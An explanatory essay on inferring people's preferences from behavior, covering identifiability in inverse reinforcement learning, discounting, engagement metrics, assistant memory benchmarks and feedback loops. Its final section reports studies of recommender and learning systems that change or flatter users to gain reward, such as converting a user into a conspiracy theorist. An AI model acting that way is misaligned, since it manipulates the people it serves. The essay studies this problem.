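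Preferring simple explanations is not a reliable way to rule out absurd ones, such as that a person picks what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that standard, some of the simplest explanations are that she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Both need little more than a description of her behavior, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway. A sensible account of her biases would need much more detail, such as how far an arbitrary number raises the price she would pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she would pay for wine.

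The argument that the sensible account is more complex is mostly informal and may be wrong. If real desires and real biases produce her behavior, describing them could be the shortest way to generate it. But it would still be hard to use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. A program that picks the highest number on a list is about as long as one that reverses every sign and picks the lowest. Both make the same choices, but under the second program she gets what she least wants instead of what she most wants.

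Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show most of us which goal she has, but only because we would assume that she then acts sensibly toward it.

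### What could settle it?

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough for machines too. An observer who assumes that the evening user tries to pick the answer she prefers can rule out that she chooses out of habit or aims for the answer she likes less. But she could still be overrating the effort of reading a long answer. The observer has to decide whether tiredness distorts her choice or gives her a good reason to want a short answer, because watching more of her choices won't show which is true.

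She might say, "I keep asking for short answers and then regretting it." Most people would take this as strong evidence, but speech is also behavior, so using it requires an assumption about how her words relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions. That is a reason for caution, but hardly for ignoring what she says. It seems safer to assume that people usually mean it when they express regret than to assume that they always choose what they prefer.

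Another approach is to study her mistakes where her goal is known, such as in a game with a cash prize, and correct for the same mistakes elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how each kind of agent plans, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The researchers also tested versions of the method that had no known rewards to learn from. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal agent would collect by pursuing it.

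| What the method assumes about the agent's planning | Share of possible reward collected |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% |
| Nearly optimal, with random noise | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from optimal planning | 86% |
| Learned without known rewards, with no starting assumption | 3% |

The method in the last row best predicted what the agents would do. For an optimal agent in new grids, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the next best method. It predicted behavior well while learning almost nothing about the reward, which is the danger that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

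The 90% result is encouraging, but these agents had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different areas of life. For example, someone who plans carefully for a cash prize may still put off her taxes.

A bias that the observer understands can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, which does reveal it.

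### A student's evenings

*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) considers people who do something unpleasant now for the sake of a distant goal. A student spends every evening on tedious reading because she wants to pass an exam. If the record stops before the exam, or the observer's model cannot represent a plan that long, the easiest conclusion is that she enjoys the reading itself.

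A long record may not correct the mistake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boredom predicts her behavior correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if a small error about how her work leads to the goal makes it wrong on even two days, it will score worse. Selecting the model that predicts better would then select the wrong reward.

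The correct model may predict the details of behavior better. A student who reads only what is on the syllabus and skips the interesting digressions doesn't look like someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that it will always be enough to identify the correct model. They point out that for a long time, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

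Company records make the problem harder. A website may log the student's reading on most evenings but have no record of the exam, or of the internship she gets because of it. Many other datasets cover many people, but each only briefly, so an observer can't easily tell whether two students behave differently because they have different goals or because they are at different stages of the same plan.

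Procrastination can mislead an observer in the opposite direction. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who had nine days to finish a tedious task and waited until the last possible day. They compared two models of her behavior. The first assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. The second allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its worth, so its value rises steeply as it gets close. For most of the period, each further day of waiting led the first model to assign a higher probability to the false conclusion that she didn't care about the task, and after six days that probability was very high. When she finally did the task, the first model treated the whole sequence as noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

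### How patient is she?

Even an observer who knows about the exam may be unable to tell how much the student cares about it. Suppose an evening of study costs her 1 in boredom and brings a benefit of b on the day of the exam. With a daily discount factor of γ, that benefit is worth γⁿb to her n days beforehand, so she starts studying once γⁿb reaches 1. If she starts 30 days before the exam, her patience and her interest in the result could take any of these values:

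| Daily discount factor | Benefit of an evening's study (b) | How much earlier she would start if the benefit doubled |
|---|---|---|
| .99 | 1.35 | 69 days |
| .95 | 4.7 | 14 days |
| .90 | 24 | 7 days |

A patient student who cares moderately about an exam and an impatient one who cares enormously can both start studying 30 days before it and study on the same evenings. Watching them prepare for 20 similar exams wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would moving the exam, since both would just start earlier or later. Making the exam count double would distinguish them, provided that this doubles the benefit of studying and leaves each evening's reading as dull as before.

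Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction, meaning that something changes the future payoff without affecting the current one. They need some restriction because, as John Rust showed in 1994, choices alone don't reveal the discount factor in the models they use. Abbring and Daljord prove in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that an exclusion restriction narrows the possible discount factors to separate values, but can leave more than one. The student's case has a single answer because each evening's decision is so simple.

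Modeling people who give extra weight to the present requires two discount factors, one for the present against everything later and one for each further delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses economic theory to limit the shape of the payoffs. In both cases, the missing information comes from an assumption about what people value or from a change in their circumstances, not from observing them for longer.

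### Giving in to temptation

Hyperbolic discounters also change their minds as time passes, without any change in what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile beforehand:

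−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has paid and is standing in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A naive planner buys the membership because she doesn't foresee this, whereas a sophisticated planner doesn't buy it.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any single environment with a limited number of steps, even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter's behavior fits more than one reward function equally well. These reward functions lead to different predictions of what she would do if she discounted consistently, which an assistant would need to know to help her stick to her plans.

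*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such biases, false beliefs and preferences together. In one example, a person walks toward a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. In another, someone walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that leaves out temptation has to treat at least part of this behavior as noise. The paper's model can infer that both people prefer the café and that only the second foresaw the temptation.

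They then compared the model with human judges. The 120 people who had evidence that the person preferred the café gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who didn't have that evidence, more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer donut shop was open, or a simple preference for one of the shops. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

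In the hardest test, the person went to the donut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The model gave a probability of .59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 judges agreed. This is weak evidence for the model, although Evans and colleagues present it as a match. They report a margin of 7 points at 95% confidence, but the usual calculation for 50 people gives about 14, so the result is consistent with an even split among people generally. The person was also imaginary, so she had no true preference against which to check the answers. Agreement with the judges can show that the model's assumptions about temptation match people's, but not that they are correct.

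### More use, less satisfaction

Companies that run online platforms face the same ambiguity when they treat time spent as a sign of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post or video, the considered side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side carries on to the next item with probability p, whatever the considered side wants. An item is worth v on average while the considered side is interested and nothing afterward, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If she visits at all, then on average:

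session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched only because she couldn't stop. More impulsive viewing lengthens the session and lowers satisfaction. With q = .9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are as follows:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Items per session | Satisfaction |
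|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| .5 | 11 | 4 |
| .8 | 14 | 1 |
| .83 | 15 | about 0 |
| .85 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

A company that made its content steadily harder to put down would see use climb by half and then collapse. When sessions reached 14 items, the user's satisfaction would be 1. If the company had instead raised q, by offering content that held her considered interest for 14 items, and p were zero, her satisfaction would be 7. Session length is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Her return the next day shows only that her satisfaction isn't negative.

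If a change makes content both harder to resist and more enjoyable, a user's satisfaction can rise with her use for a while before the two diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl because the guests keep emptying it. This serves the guests well if the bowl contains salad, but perhaps not if it contains potato chips.

This theory doesn't measure how often people are in such a conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results fit the model, but they would also fit a user with no inner conflict who had never found out how little she enjoyed the platform. The model also assumes that her considered side's wishes are her real preferences. Her clicks can't show whether that is true either, and some people may think their considered side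 is too strict. A company willing to trust users' considered side could ask a small sample of them whether their time was well spent, and learn something that viewing data can't reveal.

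## What do AI assistants infer about users from their conversations?

An assistant can learn more from a conversation than a video platform can from a viewing log, because users explain what they need and sometimes why. The evening user may mention the deadline that makes her want short answers. To use that information next month, the assistant has to store it, find it again and judge whether it still applies.

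### How assistants store what users reveal

The simplest way for an assistant to remember a user is to keep the conversation and reread it whenever it answers. The model can also write notes about the user and revise them as new conversations arrive. A retrieval system instead breaks conversations into short facts and looks up the few that are closest in meaning to the current question. An assistant that can use software tools may also search the old files directly. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes another option, which is to train the user's preferences into the model by adjusting its parameters. The parameters don't record when the user expressed a preference, so an old one fades only if later training overrides it or, as in NS-DPO, the developer gives old data less weight.

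*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods that need no training by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same users' histories in four forms. One task was to answer a question after a short-lived interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise, had ended. Another was to find an old post from a vague description.

| Form of the history | Are the items dated? | Handling ended interests | Finding an old post |
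|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Yes | 73% | 49% |
| Written notes | Instructions don't require it | 80% | 6% |
| Retrieved facts, using the product Mem0 | Yes | 57% | 26% |
| Search through files | Yes | 68% | 56% |

Mem0 dates its facts but did worst on ended interests, so dates alone evidently don't solve the problem. About half of its answers relied on an outdated preference, compared with about a quarter for the notes. Retrieval by meaning ranks a fact about a cruise highly for any question about travel, even after the cruise is over. A model that writes notes reads the history in order and can delete its note about the cruise once the user stops mentioning it.

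But notes lose detail as they are updated. Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines, and in the standard version about 83% of the ideas remained at the end. Such notes can give a general picture of someone's tastes, but they aren't detailed enough for finding a particular post. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a memory should also record how recent a preference is, what evidence contradicts it and when it stops applying. A company's own assistant may already do some of this, and its rules for dating or deleting entries may differ from those of the versions tested.

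### Forgetting, not updating and overgeneralizing

An assistant can get the evening user wrong in three ways. It can forget by June that she said in March she wants short answers. It can fail to update, and keep sending short answers after she takes a job that makes her want detailed explanations. It can also treat a passing state as lasting, by saving "prefers short answers" as a permanent fact about her when she wanted them only during a busy fortnight.

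More storage or better search can fix forgetting. The other two failures need opposite fixes, because an assistant that updates too slowly should give recent behavior more weight, while one that mistakes a busy two weeks for a preference should give it less. A benchmark that contains only lasting changes will therefore reward an assistant for treating the user's latest behavior as a lasting preference.

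### States or scoring errors?

How often an assistant risks the third failure depends on how much of what people write reflects a passing state. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* tries to measure this with Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 users. Each user's posts come from different communities, such as one about personal finance and one about relationships.

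Two programs first extracted features from each post. One matched words against lists, such as lists of emotional terms, and the other used the language model GPT-4o to find psychological patterns. GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author, once from each set of features, which produced scores on 26 scales. On average, differences between people accounted for 26 to 28% of the variance in these scores, and variation within the same person accounted for the other 72 to 74%. The researchers take this to mean that the scores reflected people's temporary states more than their stable traits.

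That conclusion is weaker than it seems because the method estimates state and noise together. The 72 to 74% therefore includes all scoring error, which seems to be large. The two ways of scoring the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. If their errors are independent, only about 6% of the variance in a typical score reflects something both scoring methods detect.

The researchers reply that the two methods agree on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of .71 across the 26 scales. But their formula uses raw scores, and most people score higher on benevolence than on a taste for gambling, so even two strangers' profiles would correlate. Comparing the .71 with the average correlation for randomly paired posts would show how much of the agreement is specific to each post's author.

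Even the 26% of variance between persons may be mostly an artifact. Suppose every score were a random number with a variance of 1. Averages of three such scores would still differ from person to person, with a variance of 1/3. A method that doesn't subtract this would attribute (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, of the variance to lasting differences that don't exist. The paper acknowledges that this inflates its between-person share. Removing the inflation from the overall average of .273 leaves about .04.

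This also weakens two of the paper's other arguments. The researchers say that noise would make the results vary more from scale to scale, but with 1,667 users, pure noise would put every scale close to 25%. They also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 95% of users showed at least two types and 51% showed three. If each post's type were assigned at random with equal odds, the figures would be 97% and 56%.

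Two of the same researchers have since corrected the estimate in *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), putting the between-person share at about 1% for the Big Five traits. They take this as support for the view that behavior varies mostly within people, but their correction leaves scoring errors in the within-person part. If 6% of the variance in scores were real, and lasting differences between people made up a fifth of that, the between-person share would also be about 1%. So the low figure doesn't show that Reddit users lack stable traits.

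The scores contain some real signal. For instance, both methods found more neuroticism in posts to a forum about suicide and more concern with security in posts about personal finance. These differences show that the topic and the community affect how people write, but not how much a particular person's state matters beyond that.

The paper's claim that language models are "state-blind" also needs qualifying. Three models were each given a psychological profile and a question, and an anxious profile changed their answers about as much as a confident one. But the instructions told the models to answer as the person in the profile, so the experiment tested role-playing, not whether a model notices that a user is anxious and responds helpfully.

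### Six months of simulated conversations

*HorizonBench* tests for the second failure, which is failing to update when a preference changes. Its 4,245 questions concern 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 4,300 turns. A program determines when a life event changes a user's preferences, and a language model writes the conversations to match. The user mentions the event without naming the new preference, although she may express it later. The tested model then chooses among five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

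In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia asks for comfort after a breakup in September and enjoys replies that tell stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant and a heritage award, the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a quick confidence boost. The right answer is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong answers is a story.

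A real person with this history might like stories when she is heartbroken and plans when she has a debate to win. That would be a lasting if-then pattern, with no change in preference. The correct explanation is known here because the program created the user, but the conversations may fit both.

The designers checked whether people could infer the changes by showing three annotators a user's old preference and what she had said about the life event. Across 60 questions, the majority chose the intended new preference 87% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Someone who already knows which event and preference to consider can therefore reasonably infer most of the changes.

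The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was about 26%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance because the designers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the user's history.

Suppose that one of the five replies to each question sounds best to anyone who doesn't know the user, and that this reply is right 20% of the time. The filter removes the questions where it is right, so a model that ignores the history and picks the best-sounding reply will get every remaining question wrong. Five models guessing independently would all miss about 33% of questions, but the real filter kept only 9.4% of the candidates, so the right answer must often have been apparent without the history. The surviving questions are unusual because the current conversation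 tends to point away from the user's preference. Relaxing the filter to require only three wrong answers out of five raised the average score by 11.9 points.

The filter also lowers scores on preferences that never changed. The models averaged 27.9% on these and 25.1% on preferences that had changed, so failing to update explains only a small part of the low scores. On changed preferences, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The difference amounts to about three extra outdated answers per 100 questions.

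The excess also depends on which language model wrote the conversations. The share was 38.2% for histories by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% for histories by the other two models, both about what an even spread would produce. It was higher still, at around 50%, in tests with shorter histories or the relaxed filter. Models choose outdated preferences too often in some of these tests, but the excess varies too much for any single figure to be a good guide to real conversations.

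The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment with two newer models and 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

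Cutting the long history down to just the evidence didn't help the models, so finding the evidence was not their main problem. Stating the change in preference outright raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, which suggests that the models often fail to work out what an event implies for a preference. But GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions after reading the new preference in plain words, so it must also have trouble using what it knows to choose a reply. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% is higher than any of the 25 earlier models' scores on the full set, though the two sets of questions differ.

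Retrieval did badly because a conversation about a new job rarely mentions how the user likes her questions answered, so a search for that preference is unlikely to find that conversation. A standard keyword search returned the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking the same number of turns at random. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% when it received only retrieved or recent turns.

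Notes lowered scores on this test, although in PersonaMem-v3 they did best on interests that had ended. An assistant only has to drop an entry from its notes to stop recommending cruises, whereas the restaurant owner's assistant needs the details from which it could infer something new.

### A month of real clicks

The histories in PersonaMem-v3 start from real behavior and contain more than a million records of how people engaged with social media posts over 30 days, including likes, comments, long views and skips. About 95% of these signals are implicit, such as watching a video to the end. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests and found that 77% were reinforced as the month went on, 13% faded, 8% were emerging, and 1% were brief bursts.

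The share of interests that are passing is probably higher than 1%. The researchers counted only interests that were sustained enough to have a trajectory, which probably excluded most of the brief ones. A month is also too short to identify a lasting preference. Someone planning a wedding may look at dresses and venues every day for 30 days and never again after the ceremony.

To protect privacy, the source dataset also drew each of the 200 synthetic "users" from the combined records of about ten people with similar interests. If ten people each spent three days looking at kitchen renovations at different times of the month, the synthetic user would show a steady interest in kitchens, and so a reinforced preference, even though each person's interest was brief. Pooling could also create an apparent decline in interest, for example if the most enthusiastic member of the group left the platform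 halfway through.

The benchmark's distinction between long-term and short-term preferences has a related weakness, because its thresholds count actions rather than days. A long-term preference needs a support score of at least 20 if the evidence is explicit, while a short-term one needs only three points. Each like or comment that agrees with the preference adds one point, so one long evening of likes could in principle provide much of the support for a "long-term" preference. The user would be in the same state for many of those actions, as with ten messages from one tired evening.

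Such records are even weaker evidence of values. They can show that someone keeps watching videos about home burglaries, but she may value security, have just moved to a new neighborhood, or enjoy crime stories. The researchers had GPT-5.5 infer deeper motives from patterns of hashtags and check them against psychological theories, but they had no answers from the users to compare with the results. A month is also far too short to observe values changing at the rate found in panel studies. If values lose about 2% of their correlation in a year, they lose less than 0.2% in a month. The fading 13% are therefore almost certainly changes in attention or circumstances.

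The records are better suited to testing predictions of behavior. In one task, a system ranks 16 posts, one of which the user engages with next. It gets full marks for putting that post first, partial marks for second to fifth place, and nothing below that. A random order would score about 18% on average, and the eight systems in the test scored between 25% and 35%. Even with thousands of earlier actions to draw on, they predicted the user's next action only somewhat better than chance. The limit on predicting a single act from an average, which troubled Mischel, probably applies here too.

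### Which tests cover which failure?

*VitaBench 2.0* tests whether assistants can act on what they learn about users. It has 56 users created by hand, with more than 2,000 preferences in total, and tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. Between tasks, the assistant sees new conversations and records of the user's behavior, many of them irrelevant or misleading. Some preferences appear, disappear or change over time.

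One of the stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 46% of the tasks on average when it had the full history and answered without extended reasoning, but it completed only 27% of them on all four attempts. The same evidence about the same user can therefore lead to a good choice on one attempt and a bad one on the next, so the assistant itself adds noise. Using written notes as memory raised the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 14% to 23%, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 43%.

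| Benchmark | Forgetting | Not updating | Treating a passing state as lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HorizonBench* | Partly, through unchanged preferences | Yes | No, since states never alter a user's preferences |
| PersonaMem-v3 | Yes, through searches for old posts | Partly | Yes, through interests that expire |
| *VitaBench 2.0* | As part of one overall score | As part of one overall score | Only indirectly, through misleading behavior |

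Other benchmarks test how models handle outdated information. *HorizonBench* describes STALE, which tests whether a model notices that a later remark invalidates an earlier fact or preference, and Memora, which penalizes answers that rely on obsolete memories. EvoArena, according to Jiang and colleagues, tests whether agents keep track of a changing environment. A good score on EvoArena wouldn't show that an agent can track changes in a person, who may give no clear sign of having changed.

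PersonaMem-v3 tests the third failure most directly, but only for temporary interests, like the cruise, whose end is fairly easy to recognize. The end of fatigue or stress is harder to recognize, because these states change how someone wants to be treated without changing what they talk about, and because they recur.

### How far can simulated users stand in for people?

These benchmarks use simulated users because nobody can look up a real user's true preference. If a program changes a simulated user's preference on day 45, the designers know that an assistant is wrong to rely on the old preference on day 60. Simulated users can therefore test whether an assistant remembers a fact or follows a clear change. They can't show how often preferences change in real life or how long real moods last, because the designers choose those numbers. *HorizonBench* did base its rate of change on a survey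 of people, though that rate may include a good deal of noise in their ratings.

Simulated people can also be too consistent. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play each of the Reddit users in Chameleon. When the model received a fixed description of the person, differences between people accounted for 91% of the variance in its ratings. Mentioning the community where the person was posting reduced this to 80%, and a version that first selected a state to suit the person and the community reduced it to 29%.

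The researchers compare these figures with 1% for the real users. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the real users' scores contain all the errors of inferring personality from a post. A fairer comparison may be with the everyday reports that Bauditz and colleagues collected, in which about half of the variance was between people. The fixed characters were too consistent even by that standard, so an assistant that practiced on them would learn to trust first impressions too much.

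Harry and Feng also prove, under certain assumptions, that simulations with fixed descriptions can't reproduce what is distinctive about a person's response to a situation. The main assumption is that the description contains no information about that response. If it gives only Eva's average taste for brevity, the model can't predict that she wants short answers about spreadsheets and long ones about her health. A description that listed her preferences for each task would break the assumption, and Harry and Feng accept that one built from a person's own behavior in many situations could too. The result is therefore a good reason to collect records of that behavior, but it doesn't rule out detailed descriptions.

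Small changes in wording can also matter. In a second test, simulated people rated advertisements for a clinical trial, and the researchers compared six effects with the results of a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. The simulation got the direction of five effects right when it used a fixed description of each person's trust in the healthcare system, but none after the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme.

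Simulation could test the third failure better than any of these benchmarks. Designers could create pairs of users who behave identically for two weeks, asking for short answers every evening. One has started a job that leaves her less time, and the other has a deadline. Each mentions her reason once, and the test questions come a month later, after the deadline has passed. To be right about both users, an assistant would have to use their reasons, because always following recent behavior would give the wrong answer for the second user and never updating would give the wrong answer for the first.

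## What if the system changes the preferences it is learning?

These benchmarks use simulated users whose histories are fixed in advance, so the assistant's replies can't change what the users want. Real users may adapt to the answers they get. An assistant that acts on a wrong estimate of a user's preferences can then shift the preferences to match it, and later data will seem to confirm that the estimate was right all along.

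### Three rounds

Suppose the evening user starts with no preference between short and long answers. In each round, the assistant offers both lengths on ten evenings and counts her choices. For the next 20 evenings, it gives her only the length she has chosen more often so far. As she gets used to that length, each of these answers shifts the difference in her reward between the two lengths by .05 in its favor. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

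| Round | Her real chance of picking short | Times she picks short | Assistant's estimate from all rounds so far | Her real chance 20 evenings later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | 7 of 10 | .70 | .73 |
| 2 | .73 | 7 of 10 | .70 | .88 |
| 3 | .88 | 9 of 10 | .77 | .95 |

The first seven picks were luck. Someone with no preference splits ten choices 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The estimate of .70 was wrong when the assistant made it, but 20 evenings later it was nearly right, and the second round seemed to confirm it. If she had picked the long answer seven times at the start, the same process would have left her with a .05 chance of picking the short one.

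The assistant's records don't show any of this, because a user whose chance had always been .77 could easily produce counts of 7, 7 and 9. A Kalman filter would track her changing taste, but it wouldn't show what was changing it. The example also assumes that nothing pulls her taste back toward the middle. If she has a settled disposition, as Kiley and Vaisey found people do on most survey questions, it might return there once she received both lengths again, but an assistant that is confident in its estimate has no reason to provide both.

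The figure of .05 is invented, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulate users with a similar rule in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). A user's interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it and doesn't click. Of the five recommenders they compared, the two with perfect knowledge of the user drove her interests to extremes fastest. Two standard algorithms that learned from her clicks were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. A more accurate system can therefore change its users more. However, the rule assumes that users become more interested in what they click on, and seeing the same thing repeatedly could instead bore them and reduce their interest.

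A user may also take the assistant's behavior as information about herself ("it keeps my answers short, so I must like them that way"). Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this kind of double counting for beliefs. Each person makes noisy observations of some unknown quantity. A language model learns from everyone's views, and everyone learns from the model's, but both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence. If the model gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ and each of n people gives the model's view a weight of λ₂, the group never converges on the truth when

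n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above .1 are enough. With one person, at least one side has to give the other's view more weight than its own, so a loop between one user and her private assistant needs much larger weights than a loop through a model that many people share. Qiu and colleagues also found sudden, sustained drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions of GPT came out. That fits their hypothesis, but diversity rose in some cases, and a new version can change who uses a product and what they use it for.

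### A reward that depends on the user's state

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for taking action a in situation s and reaching situation s′ then depends on θ, and is written R_θ(s, a, s′). An action can change θ as well as the situation.

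In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. Showing him one at every step therefore totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

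Such a system can influence Bob even if its designers don't intend it to. They may only have assumed that his preferences are fixed and counted each click as the same kind of reward, whatever state he was in when he clicked. Changing his preferences is then one way for the system to get more clicks.

Shortening the system's optimization horizon, the number of steps ahead it counts reward, would protect Bob. A system that counts reward only one step ahead has no time to gain reward from converting him, and it can't learn forms of influence that take many steps. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems where the user can change once and never change back, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after it than without it.

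But a short horizon can also leave out the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less, so a system has an incentive to avoid it only if it optimizes over a longer horizon. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Eight answers to "whose reward?"

If the user's reward function changes, designers have to decide which version of it to use when judging the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

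| Whose reward counts | What the system aims for | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | The best total by her starting preferences | Locks those preferences in, and can make her later self miserable |
| Current self | The best total, with each step judged by who she is at the time | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Current self, next step only | The best next step | Still allows influence that works at once, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
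| Final self | The best total by her preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so winning her approval by any means pays |
| The selves she would have had without the system | The best total by those preferences | Can't help her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
| Current self, under a constraint | The best total among plans that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | May allow little except doing nothing |
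| One privileged self | The best total by preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that self, and serving it can still change her |
| Every self she could become | A plan that none of them likes less than doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one without making another worse off | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change them. This flaw is the least obvious, because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, which both changes his preferences and makes him unhappy.

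They compare the usual training of language models on human feedback to serving the final self, because people judge an answer after reading it. People may therefore favor an answer that flatters them or hides a weakness.

Doing nothing is also hard to define for an assistant, because every answer has some length. Suppose it means alternating between short and long answers. The evening user could come to love either short or long answers, and each of these possible selves would object to getting her favorite length less than half the time. Under the last rule in the table, the assistant would have to give equal numbers of short and long answers forever.

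These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often. For a minor preference such as answer length, several of the rules would probably do little harm.

### What weeks of use do to people

Most of the best evidence on influence comes from randomized experiments. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation and crime. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed people's party identification or their hostility toward the other side.

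The researchers think the effect persisted because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off. So part of what lasted was the list of accounts users followed, which kept supplying similar posts.

In a second experiment, behavior changed for weeks although users' tastes may not have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who were shown more of the clips, and the increase outlasted the campaign by weeks. The researchers think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, corrected its estimate when those users responded to the clips, and then showed them more celebrity videos. Someone who saw only the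 usage logs might have concluded that users' tastes had changed.

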